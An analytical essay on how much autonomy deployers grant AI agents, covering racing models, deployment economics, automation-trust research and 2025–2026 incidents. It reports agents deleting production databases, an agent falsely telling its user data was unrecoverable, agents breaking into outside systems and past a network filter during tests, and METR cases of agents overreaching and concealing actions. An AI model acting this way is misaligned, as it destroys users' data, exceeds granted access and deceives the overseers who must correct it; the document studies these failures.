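### Competitors and lower bars

Competition can lower a deployer's bar without any new evidence about reliability. With the 100 evenly spread bars, 80 deployers have dropped review once the agent reaches 98%, and 20 still require it. Suppose that from then on, each deployer that drops review makes the others anxious enough to lower their bars by a tenth of a point. When the agent reaches 99%, ten more deployers drop review. That lowers the remaining bars by a full point, so the last ten drop review too, even though they had originally wanted an agent better than 99%.

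In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how far a competitor might cut safety to stay ahead. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1, and the team whose capability minus s is highest wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between them.

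Suppose the teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It can also overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and then it can expect about s − Δ. Overtaking is worthwhile when

s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which is the same as

s > Δ/e

So the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), that level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity still at 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety.

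Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Information about capabilities also increases the danger. A leader that knows exactly how close its rival is will cut safety to match, while teams that don't know where they stand tend to be more careful.

The model fits AI developers better than most deployers. Companies that use agents for invoices or customer service aren't competing for a single prize, and one agent's mistake doesn't usually ruin them all. If a company's agent deletes its database, that company pays for the damage and its rivals may gain customers, so it has a reason for caution that the racing teams lack. That reason is weaker when the loss falls on outsiders, or when managers hear about competitors' savings before competitors' accidents.

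Evidence that competition makes deployers loosen permissions is thin. Osborne warned in January 2026 that if the gap in AI use kept growing, some countries would fall behind in ways that would be hard to reverse, but he was writing about countries, not deployers. His own figures also give some reason to doubt that late adopters are stuck. Vietnam and Pakistan are among the leading users of agentic tools, with more than twice the per-person use of advanced features such as data analysis and Codex, so a country doesn't have to be rich to adopt AI quickly.

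Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from its own models, provides more direct evidence about developers. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the racing model, similarly, the leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. But the policy covers how Anthropic develops models, not which approvals customers should remove.

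Competition may lead a company to set production targets for its employees. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues examined 802 developers under a mandate to double output. A developer under such a mandate who has to approve nine commands for each repair could save time by letting the agent run them without approval, even with no new evidence that the agent is reliable.

In China, the rush to adopt OpenClaw showed signs of competitive pressure. The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw* attributes much of the interest to entrepreneurs' and developers' fear of missing out. Tencent and other companies held installation drives in Shanghai, where technicians set up the agent on people's own computers. People who installed it because everyone else seemed to be probably hadn't decided what error rate they would accept and checked the agent against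 it.

### When better AI leads a firm to deploy less

A more capable agent doesn't always persuade a company to use it more widely. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, α, and how much to spend on securing it, d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability and μ is how well the firm has organised itself to benefit from AI. The α² term reflects the growing difficulty of fitting AI into more of the firm's work. Wider deployment raises the chance of a breach, and security spending lowers it. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where λ is higher if the firm handles sensitive data or can't contain an intrusion.

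Unusually, θ increases the damage as well as the benefit. Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI more access to data and more authority to act before building controls that limit what a compromised system could reach.

For a given level of deployment, the firm should keep adding security until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. If λθ is above 1, this gives

d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

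Substituting this into the profit and choosing the best α gives

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

The benefit of capability rises in proportion to θ, but the cost of security rises with the square root of θ. When λ is above 1, the cost grows faster at first, so better AI reduces deployment until θ reaches λ. After that, deployment rises again. The table uses invented values, with μ set to 5.

| Capability (θ) | Deployment with no security risk | Deployment when breaches are costly (λ = 4) | Security spending when λ = 4 | Deployment when breaches are milder (λ = 1) |
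|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 9 |

When breaches are costly, the firm deploys less after capability quadruples, even though it spends twice as much on security. Its profit at the best choice is α²/2, which falls from 4.5 to 2. The firm would refuse a free upgrade if it could keep the weaker AI.

Deployment can also grow suddenly in the same model. If the firm with θ = 4 improves its access controls and containment enough to lower λ from 4 to 1, its best level of deployment triples from 2 to 6, without any change in the AI. Choi expects firms to reduce λ slowly because it depends on systems they have built up over years. But if a vendor supplied an effective sandbox to thousands of customers in one update, λ could fall for many of them at once.

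These results depend on the link between capability and authority. If a firm gives each agent only the access its task requires, a more capable agent needn't cause more damage, and deployment rises with capability in the usual way. The model covers only breaches by attackers, not an agent's own mistakes. Its α measures how widely the firm uses AI rather than permitted autonomy, which is what each agent may do without asking. Still, the model helps explain why a bank might ban a tool that hobbyists install, since both may have access to the same AI model but face very different losses from a breach.

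### Permission can contract

Chinese banks and agencies had to withdraw permission for OpenClaw as well as refuse it. The Indian Express reports that many employees had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that the software could be checked and perhaps removed. Some notices extended the ban to personal phones on company networks, while others allowed OpenClaw with prior approval.

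AI developers also restricted their own agents in the summer of 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepared its latest models for deployment, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

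In another incident at OpenAI on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached outside testers, so the interruption to new models was temporary.

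These pauses affected the companies' own training and testing far more than their customers' settings, but they show that a developer can withdraw autonomy within days when it runs the agents on its own systems and has a strong reason to act. OpenClaw's developers have much less control over copies that run on other people's computers. They can publish a safer version, but somebody has to install it on each machine.

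### One company and the whole economy

A company can multiply its agents' unsupervised work overnight without making much difference to the economy. Suppose 1,000 companies each let their agents work unsupervised for a combined ten hours a day. If one company raises this to 100 hours, the daily total across all companies rises from 10,000 hours to 10,090, or less than 1%. If 600 companies do the same on one day, the total jumps to 64,000. If those 600 change at different times spread evenly over two years, each still makes a sudden leap, but the daily total grows by about 2,250 hours each month.

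OpenClaw's growth was somewhere between these cases. It spread to users in many countries within weeks, but *ASTELD* cites a count that found no Fortune 500 customers as of April, so large American companies had apparently not adopted it officially. Some of their employees may have used it anyway. Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organisations had OpenClaw running without IT approval, although Trend Micro sells software for finding such installations. Agents at such a company may be using much more autonomy than its managers think they have permitted.

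Official support doesn't guarantee heavy use either, as OpenAI's data on Codex showed. A new default can remove approval prompts at thousands of companies in a day, but the other obstacles to wider use remain. An economy-wide jump is therefore most plausible in software development, where many companies have already overcome those obstacles and depend on the same few vendors.

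## What goes wrong when agents get more autonomy than they can handle?

Suddenly giving agents more autonomy does little harm if they are reliable enough for the work. If they aren't, people run into problems that researchers had already studied in cockpits, ships and paper mills.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named several ways people go wrong with automation. "Misuse" means relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. "Disuse" means neglecting it, often because of false alarms. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without considering the effect on the people involved, who are left with whatever work the machine doesn't do.

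*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains misuse and disuse partly through trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) likewise notes that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them.

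Misuse resembles excess autonomy and disuse resembles unused autonomy, but not exactly. For example, approving an agent's commands without reading them is misuse even when the agent's permissions are limited.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust should also have resolution, meaning it changes noticeably when capability does, and specificity, meaning it applies to a particular function at a particular time. Suppose an agent gets 99% of test repairs and 61% of live deployments right, and its user believes it gets 80% of both right. If she assigns the two jobs equally often, her trust is correct on average, but she will check the repairs too closely and the deployments too little.

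Several of these findings plausibly carry over to AI agents. Parasuraman and Riley wrote that monitoring depends partly on workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how visible its current state is. A programmer who runs five agents has a lot to watch, sees long stretches of correct work, and may get only a summary of what each agent did, so they can easily miss errors.

Assigning sceptical people to watch the agents may not help much. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for the others. This is only one result, but it suggests that a trusting temperament isn't the main problem. Relaxed supervision also isn't always complacent. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a MITRE research review, gives the definition of complacency used in American aviation safety reporting, which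 requires an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Someone who stops checking an agent after good evidence that it repairs tests reliably doesn't meet that definition.

The older research fits agents less well in other respects. Unlike an autopilot, which has fixed functions and will behave much the same next month, an agent takes open-ended requests, and its vendor may replace the underlying model overnight. An agent can also describe its own work in fluent, confident prose. Lee and See noted that people respond socially to computers and that wording affects whether they accept software, so an agent's style could lead people to trust it more even if it is no more reliable.

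### The agent gets its user's access

An agent often starts with access that somebody arranged for another purpose. Suppose an accounts clerk connects an agent to the company's payment system under her own login so that it can read invoices. Her login also lets her approve payments of up to $50,000, which she does twice a year, and she would notice if a payment looked odd. The agent can now approve those payments too, although it only needs to read invoices.

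A survey reported in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) suggests that such arrangements are common. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Of these, 31% said that agents at their organisation operate under a human user's identity, and 43% said that agents use shared accounts. Only 18% said that an agent's own permissions typically determine its access. Just over half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access originally meant for a human or another system.

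This survey asked people whether they agreed that AI agents often receive more access than their tasks need, and 53% agreed somewhat and 21% strongly. Choi cites the combined 74% as the share of organisations that give agents more privileges than necessary, but the figure measures professional opinion, and the survey did not audit any agent's permissions.

Aembit, which paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, sells access management for AI agents, so it had an interest in the answer. Also, 18% of respondents said their organisation used no agents, so some of them may have been judging agents they had never managed. The answers about logins and accounts are probably more informative than the 74% figure, since they describe arrangements a security professional could know about.

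The usual remedy is "least privilege", which means giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. This takes work. In the survey, 27% of respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes four days or more, and another 32% didn't know. Letting the agent use an existing login may take a few minutes, so a team under pressure can easily grant far more access than it would have chosen with more time.

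### Why better agents can get worse supervision

A permission prompt works like an alarm, and nearly all of the alarms are false. Parasuraman and Riley noted that designers often balance false alarms against missed dangers without considering how rare the danger is. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and the agent asks about every command, the user has to approve 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to refuse a dangerous command after only one session of such prompts.

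This loss of attention can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful commands in every 1,000 and an attentive user catches nine of them. A new model proposes only one, but after months of harmless requests the user catches such commands just 10% of the time. On average, 0.9 harmful commands per 1,000 now get through, compared with one before, even though the agent proposes a tenth as many.

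### Actions that nobody can undo

Agents increasingly act through shell commands and APIs, which programs use to control one another. Chen and colleagues explain that one command can replace many clicks, which often makes the agent's work faster and easier to log. Doing so much with one command also makes each mistake more consequential. A person deleting 400 files one by one may notice the error after the third, but an agent can delete them all with one command.

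In Anthropic's API data, 0.8% of actions are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight that nobody can undo. Most will be harmless, such as sending an ordinary email, which is partly why it is hard to decide which ones need approval.

### Errors that build on one another

If each step of a job succeeds with probability q, and the agent never repairs a mistake, a job of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step job succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step job only 37% of the time. If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

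This model is too simple for real agents. If failure were equally likely in every minute of a task, an agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes. The published 80% figures for Claude Mythos Preview are between three and four hours. It fails at short tasks more often than compounding alone would explain, perhaps because it cannot do some tasks, however short they are.

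An early mistake can also spoil later work that is otherwise correct. If an agent wrongly concludes at step 3 that it is connected to a test database, it may then carry out the next 97 steps perfectly on the live database. A reviewer who accepts the agent's premise will find nothing wrong with those steps. Short limits on unsupervised work, such as the ten-step limits that Pan and colleagues found, give a person a chance to correct the premise before the agent does much work based on it.

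### Fifty clean runs prove very little

Deployers often loosen permissions because an agent has done well so far. Suppose an agent fails once in 100 tasks on average. The chance that it completes 50 tasks without a failure is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so a deployer has a 61% chance of seeing a perfect record. To support a claim that the failure rate is below some value f with 95% confidence, the deployer needs enough clean runs that an agent failing at rate f would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. That requires

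(1 − f)ⁿ < 0.05

which works out at roughly n > 3/f. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 clean runs.

| Clean runs in a row | Chance of this record if the agent fails once in 100 tasks | Failure rate that the record rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | Above 26% |
| 50 | 61% | Above 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | Above 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | Above 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | Above 0.3% |
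| 3,000 | Practically zero | Above 0.1% |

If one run fails, the deployer needs about 4,700 runs in total to reach the same conclusion about a 0.1% failure rate.

Now suppose that 100 companies use this agent, and each stops reviewing its work if the first 50 runs are clean. About 61 of them will stop. Their agents are no better than those of the other 39, but these companies believe they have evidence of reliability. About 24 of those 61 will have their first failure during the next 50 tasks, when nobody is reviewing the work.

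Gathering better evidence is expensive and slow. With a $20 review and a $20,000 loss per error, the break-even rule requires 99.9% reliability, and checking for that with 3,000 reviews would cost $60,000. At 20 tasks per working day, the reviews would take about seven months. By then the vendor may have changed the model, in which case the count should, strictly speaking, start again. The runs must also resemble future work, since an agent that has processed 3,000 domestic invoices hasn't shown that it can handle foreign ones.

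Companies that use agents for similar jobs could pool their results. A company can also trust an agent for reasons other than its record. Lee and See found that trust is more stable when it is based on several things, including an understanding of how the automation works. If a company has given an agent no means of making payments, it doesn't need 3,000 trials to trust the agent not to make one, as long as that restriction holds.

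### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent from the programming platform Replit. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his entire live production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them.

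The agent was working in development, but the system let it write to the production database. The freeze and the rule about showing changes were apparently only instructions. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it anyway, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

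Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its tools for restoring data and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Masad also responded to the complaint about the freeze, and the command should hold in future, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Separating the databases is probably the most important change, because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions.

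The agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model can write this whether or not it describes anything that happened inside the model, so the statement is poor evidence about the cause.

A similar failure happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before they go live. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

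Reports differ on whether PocketOS chose to give the agent access to production. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* puts part of the blame on a decision to grant that access. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* instead reports that the agent used an access token it had found, and that the company hadn't realised how much the token allowed. On that account, PocketOS had in effect granted production access without deciding to, though The Verge cautions that some details come from the chatbot itself.

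Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface did not require confirmation before the deletion, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the loss, and separate backups would have made it much easier to repair.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and chaos in the operations of PocketOS's customers. The company rebuilt what it could by hand, and The Verge reports that the data could eventually be recovered.

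Chen and colleagues distinguish the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where its cause entered the system. Both deletions became visible while an agent was working, but the access that made them possible dated from the setup. Closer supervision during the work might not have helped. Experienced users interrupt an agent when something looks wrong, but this works only if they notice the problem before the harm is done, and at PocketOS Crane would have had nine seconds to notice and step in.

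### When agents exceed their authorised scope

In both cases, the agent had enough access to do what it did. In other incidents in 2026, agents entered systems that nobody had authorised them to use.

In June an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists this as reported unauthorised access to a statistics portal during a research task.

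From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*, but the agents had already obtained solutions to the test. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that OpenAI failed to notice for days and that the FBI became involved.

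On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. According to the AI Incident Database, in one case the model stopped after it recognised that its target was real. Willison reports that Google chose not to disclose similar intrusions by its model, on the grounds that the model had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it identified a real company. He also describes a September report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of shared code, in May, and that the attack had not been publicly disclosed. Any count of such incidents therefore depends heavily on what companies detect and choose to publish.

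OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing that summer. As a more lasting response, METR wants AI companies to track these incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

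In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators called it a major warning shot. A commenter there proposed a simpler explanation than hostile intent: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that. If so, an agent can exceed its limits without wanting to escape them.

Surveys can mix up excessive access and unauthorised behaviour. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. The 53% doesn't show how often agents got past an enforced limit, because an agent can exceed what a company intended while staying within what its settings allow, as apparently happened at Replit.

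### METR's collection of incidents

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contained 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR grades each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

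None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some incidents were nearly as severe as what an agent would need to do to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which it would operate outside its developer's control. METR judged that making such a deployment withstand a determined shutdown effort was well beyond the agents' observed abilities. The collection predates the attack on Hugging Face, so that judgement may need revision.

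The 44 cases don't show how often agents misbehave. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting ones. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may reflect Anthropic's willingness to publish more than how its agents compare with others. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

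One weakness of the grading is that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, placed the incidents within METR's severity tiers, and seven of the incidents involve that same model. Still, METR excluded tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour and believes that most of the publicly documented cases happened during real use. The incidents are therefore better evidence about ordinary work than such tests would be.

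### Does permission limit what an agent does?

An agent's settings can allow actions that its deployer didn't mean to permit, as in Lemkin's case, and an agent may do more than either the deployer intended or the settings allow, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A deployer that compares warranted autonomy with its written policy may therefore miss much of the agent's excess autonomy. It would be safer to count everything that an agent's logins and tokens can reach as permitted, even if the agent has been told not to use it. To do that, a deployer has to know which agents it has, but in another survey reported by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they hadn't known about.

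A limit can also weaken as agents improve, even if no one changes it. A network filter with an obscure flaw will contain an agent that can't find the flaw, but may not contain a more capable successor. The argument that unused autonomy builds up assumes permissions stay fixed while capability grows. If a better agent can get past the old restrictions, some of the autonomy that seems unused may already be available to it.

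Getting around a limit should also reduce the autonomy an agent warrants. The break-even rule is based on how often an agent gets a job right, so an agent that completes every job but occasionally enters someone else's system would score perfectly. A deployer has to count the intrusion as an error and include the harm to outsiders, even when the work is flawless.

Permissions still matter a great deal. Many of the intrusions disclosed that summer came from security tests in which developers had asked agents to break into simulated systems, and an agent that reconciles invoices has much less reason to attempt a break-in. The Medicare case is harder to dismiss because the agent was doing research. A missing credential is a stronger limit than an instruction such as Lemkin's or Yue's, which works only if the model follows it, but the agent may still find another way in.

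## Which carries more risk, holding autonomy back or granting too much?

Unnecessary restrictions on an agent waste a little time every day. Some people fear they will also lead to much larger losses later, if deployers suddenly release the unused autonomy and go too far. Those losses would come from excess autonomy. Comparing the two mistakes therefore requires estimating how likely today's restrictions are to lead to such a release, as well as how much harm each mistake does while it lasts.

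| Criterion | Holding autonomy back | Granting too much |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood now | Probably common in coding; few signs of a harmful sudden release | Documented repeatedly, at an unknown rate |
| Size of the worst loss | Lost time, unless a later release goes too far | From a deleted database to the failure of an essential service |
| Deployments failing together | None before a release, possibly thousands after one | Often one, but many if they share a fault |
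| Visibility before harm | Approvals are easy to count, but needless ones are hard to identify | Access is easy to list, but faults may stay hidden |
| Reversibility | Settings change in seconds; lost time is gone | Settings change in seconds; a payment or a leak may be permanent |
| Benefits forgone | High where the agent is reliable and mistakes are cheap | Low at first, higher if an accident leads to a ban |

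Nobody knows how often agents are given too little autonomy or too much. But agents with too much access have wiped live databases, while unused autonomy usually means that a programmer has to click a button. OpenClaw is the closest thing so far to a sudden release of autonomy, and much of the trouble it caused came from permissions that were too broad from the start.

Holding back looks worse when many deployments could fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance that their agent fails badly this year. On average, ten will fail. If the failures are independent, the number will almost never reach 30. But if all the agents share one fault with a 1% chance of surfacing, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that they all do. If they all fail and specialists can help only 50 companies at a time, the other 950 have to wait.

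Bengio and colleagues warn that agents that share a model or tools may fail together, though they note that evidence from deployed systems is limited. Agents that already have too much autonomy can also share a fault, but a sudden release makes this worse because it exposes many deployers to the fault before anyone has found it in the first few.

Neither risk is clearly easier to see. A company can list everything its agent's logins allow, and PocketOS might have kept its database if it had made such a list. A company can also count approvals, but it can't tell which were needless without evidence of what the agent would have done alone. The danger of a sudden release is even harder for one company to see, because it depends on what everyone else does.

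### Can people take the work back?

A deployer can revoke a permission in seconds, but it also needs people who can still do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people lose a skill when they hand it over to AI. If H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work they delegate, skill changes at the rate

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning through practice and the second is forgetting. Park and colleagues conclude that someone who has lost nearly all of a skill recovers extremely slowly, even without the AI. Their equation seems to imply a milder delay, since getting from no skill to 90% takes only about three times as long as getting there from 50% if delegation stops completely (D = 0). Continued delegation is the harder problem, because in the model D keeps rising as long as the AI is more capable than the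 person.

In simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline. The evidence behind that number is thin, because the simulations used a rate of forgetting for each field that was estimated from a single observed decline. One was a 21% relative drop in how often 19 experienced endoscopists detected adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel, after 12 weeks of working with AI. Still, if the general pattern is right, a company that has left a job entirely to its agent for two years may bring back human review and find that people can no longer do it well.

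This makes excess autonomy harder to reverse than it looks from the settings. Because its losses are also large, it is the greater risk for most deployers today. The case for worrying more about unused autonomy depends mainly on how many deployments would fail together after a release, and on whether waiting before the release does any good.

### A fault that takes four weeks to repair

Suppose an agent has a fault that harms one task in 100, and its developer repairs the fault four weeks after release. If customers give the agent 100 tasks a week without review, it causes four harms before the repair. If they give it 10,000 a week, it causes 400. In general,

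harms = f × n × T

where f is the share of tasks the fault harms, n is the number of unreviewed tasks a week and T is the number of weeks until the repair.

| Path | Tasks per week before the repair | Fault rate | Harms before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual release, expanding after the repair | 100 | 1 in 100 | 4 |
| Gradual release, expanding after two weeks | 100, then 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 202 |
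| Sudden release after a wait that fixed nothing | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 400 |
| Sudden release after a wait that fixed most of the problem | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 40 |
| Sudden release after a wait that fixed nearly all of it | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |

Gradual release does well here only because customers expand their use after the fault is repaired. If they expand in the third week because the first two seemed to go well, gradual release causes about half as much harm as a sudden release. Waiting can do as well as a careful gradual release, but only if developers use the time to cut the fault rate by the same factor as the sudden release increases the number of tasks, which is 100 here. If they halve the fault rate while demand doubles, the release still causes 400 harms. The comparison therefore depends on whether waiting improves the safeguards or only lets demand build up.

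The two paths with four harms also differ in cost. Suppose customers have 10,000 tasks every week, and a person reviews each task the agent isn't allowed to do alone, at $20 per review. The gradual release then requires 39,600 reviews over the four weeks, which cost $792,000 and prevent 396 harms if the reviewers catch everything. That is $2,000 per harm, the same as the break-even figure for a 99% reliable agent. A year of waiting would require 520,000 reviews and cost $10.4 million. The gradual path is much cheaper, unless the improvement needs a full year or can't happen without the wait.

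A small release can miss a rare fault, though. In 400 tasks, a fault that harms one task in 100 has a 98% chance of showing up at least once, but one that harms one task in 10,000 has only a 4% chance. At 100 tasks a week, the rare fault would cause harm about once every two years, so the developer would probably expand the release without knowing about it. At 10,000 tasks a week, it would cause harm about once a week. Testing on old or simulated jobs before release may find rare, severe faults that a small release would miss.

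Developers can also combine the two approaches. If they first cut the fault rate to one in 10,000 and then begin with 100 tasks a week, they can expect 0.04 harms in four weeks.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for a permanent limit on agent autonomy. They worked at Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents later broke into. Their scale of autonomy has five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it picks tools and how to use them; at the fourth, it decides whether to continue; and at the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

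One paper collected claims about agents from product marketing, research, industry surveys and news, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as efficiency, privacy and safety. Some benefits grew with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more things, but the risks to safety, security and privacy grew too. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. Above that level, an agent can write its own code and may create a breach they didn't foresee.

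Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which humans keep some control. They argue that humans should keep some control even over a system built to help understand human intelligence or to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Some people want full autonomy for the first goal or expect the second to need it.

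How much this rules out depends on the definition of a fully autonomous agent. The paper's text defines it as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. The table's definition already covers ordinary coding agents, including one that repairs tests in a sandboxed copy of a program. The text's narrower definition excludes that agent because the sandbox is a predefined constraint, and this definition is much easier to defend.

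Mitchell and colleagues' analysis also shows the direction in which risks change but not by how much, so a deployer can't use it to judge whether a particular increase in autonomy is worth it. In Anthropic's data, tasks with more autonomy weren't always riskier. Claude scored both from 1 to 10, and gave sending meeting reminders 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' analysis, because deployers may give agents more freedom where little can go wrong, and an agent that handles medical records would presumably become riskier with more autonomy.

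One night in 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good argument for keeping a human in control of nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for approval prompts, because the people in 1980 had a second source of information, while a programmer often has only the agent's request.

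### Approving every action

Anthropic opposes rules that would make humans approve every action, though it doesn't argue for unlimited autonomy. It says such rules would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, because experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in. It thinks regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor and intervene. Agents can also help, it says, by stopping when they are unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

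The testers' failure to stop dangerous commands supports the point about friction. But the usage data doesn't show that stepping in works, because it doesn't distinguish timely interruptions from late ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and that oversight may develop differently where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it. The company also sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules.

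Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt that monitoring is enough. When an AI system only writes text, a person can read it before anything happens, but an agent acts directly, so people have fewer chances to intervene. They conclude that no combination of current methods makes AI reliable enough for critical uses. They make no specific recommendations, but acknowledge that keeping AI out of critical environments may sacrifice benefits, while broad deployment may increase risk if the safeguards are inadequate. They used only evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider most of the incidents that would now help compare the two.

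Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a test that applies to both positions. A human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. The founder of PocketOS had the authority to stop the agent but not the time. A programmer facing the five-hundredth approval prompt of the week may have stopped assessing them, even with time to do so.

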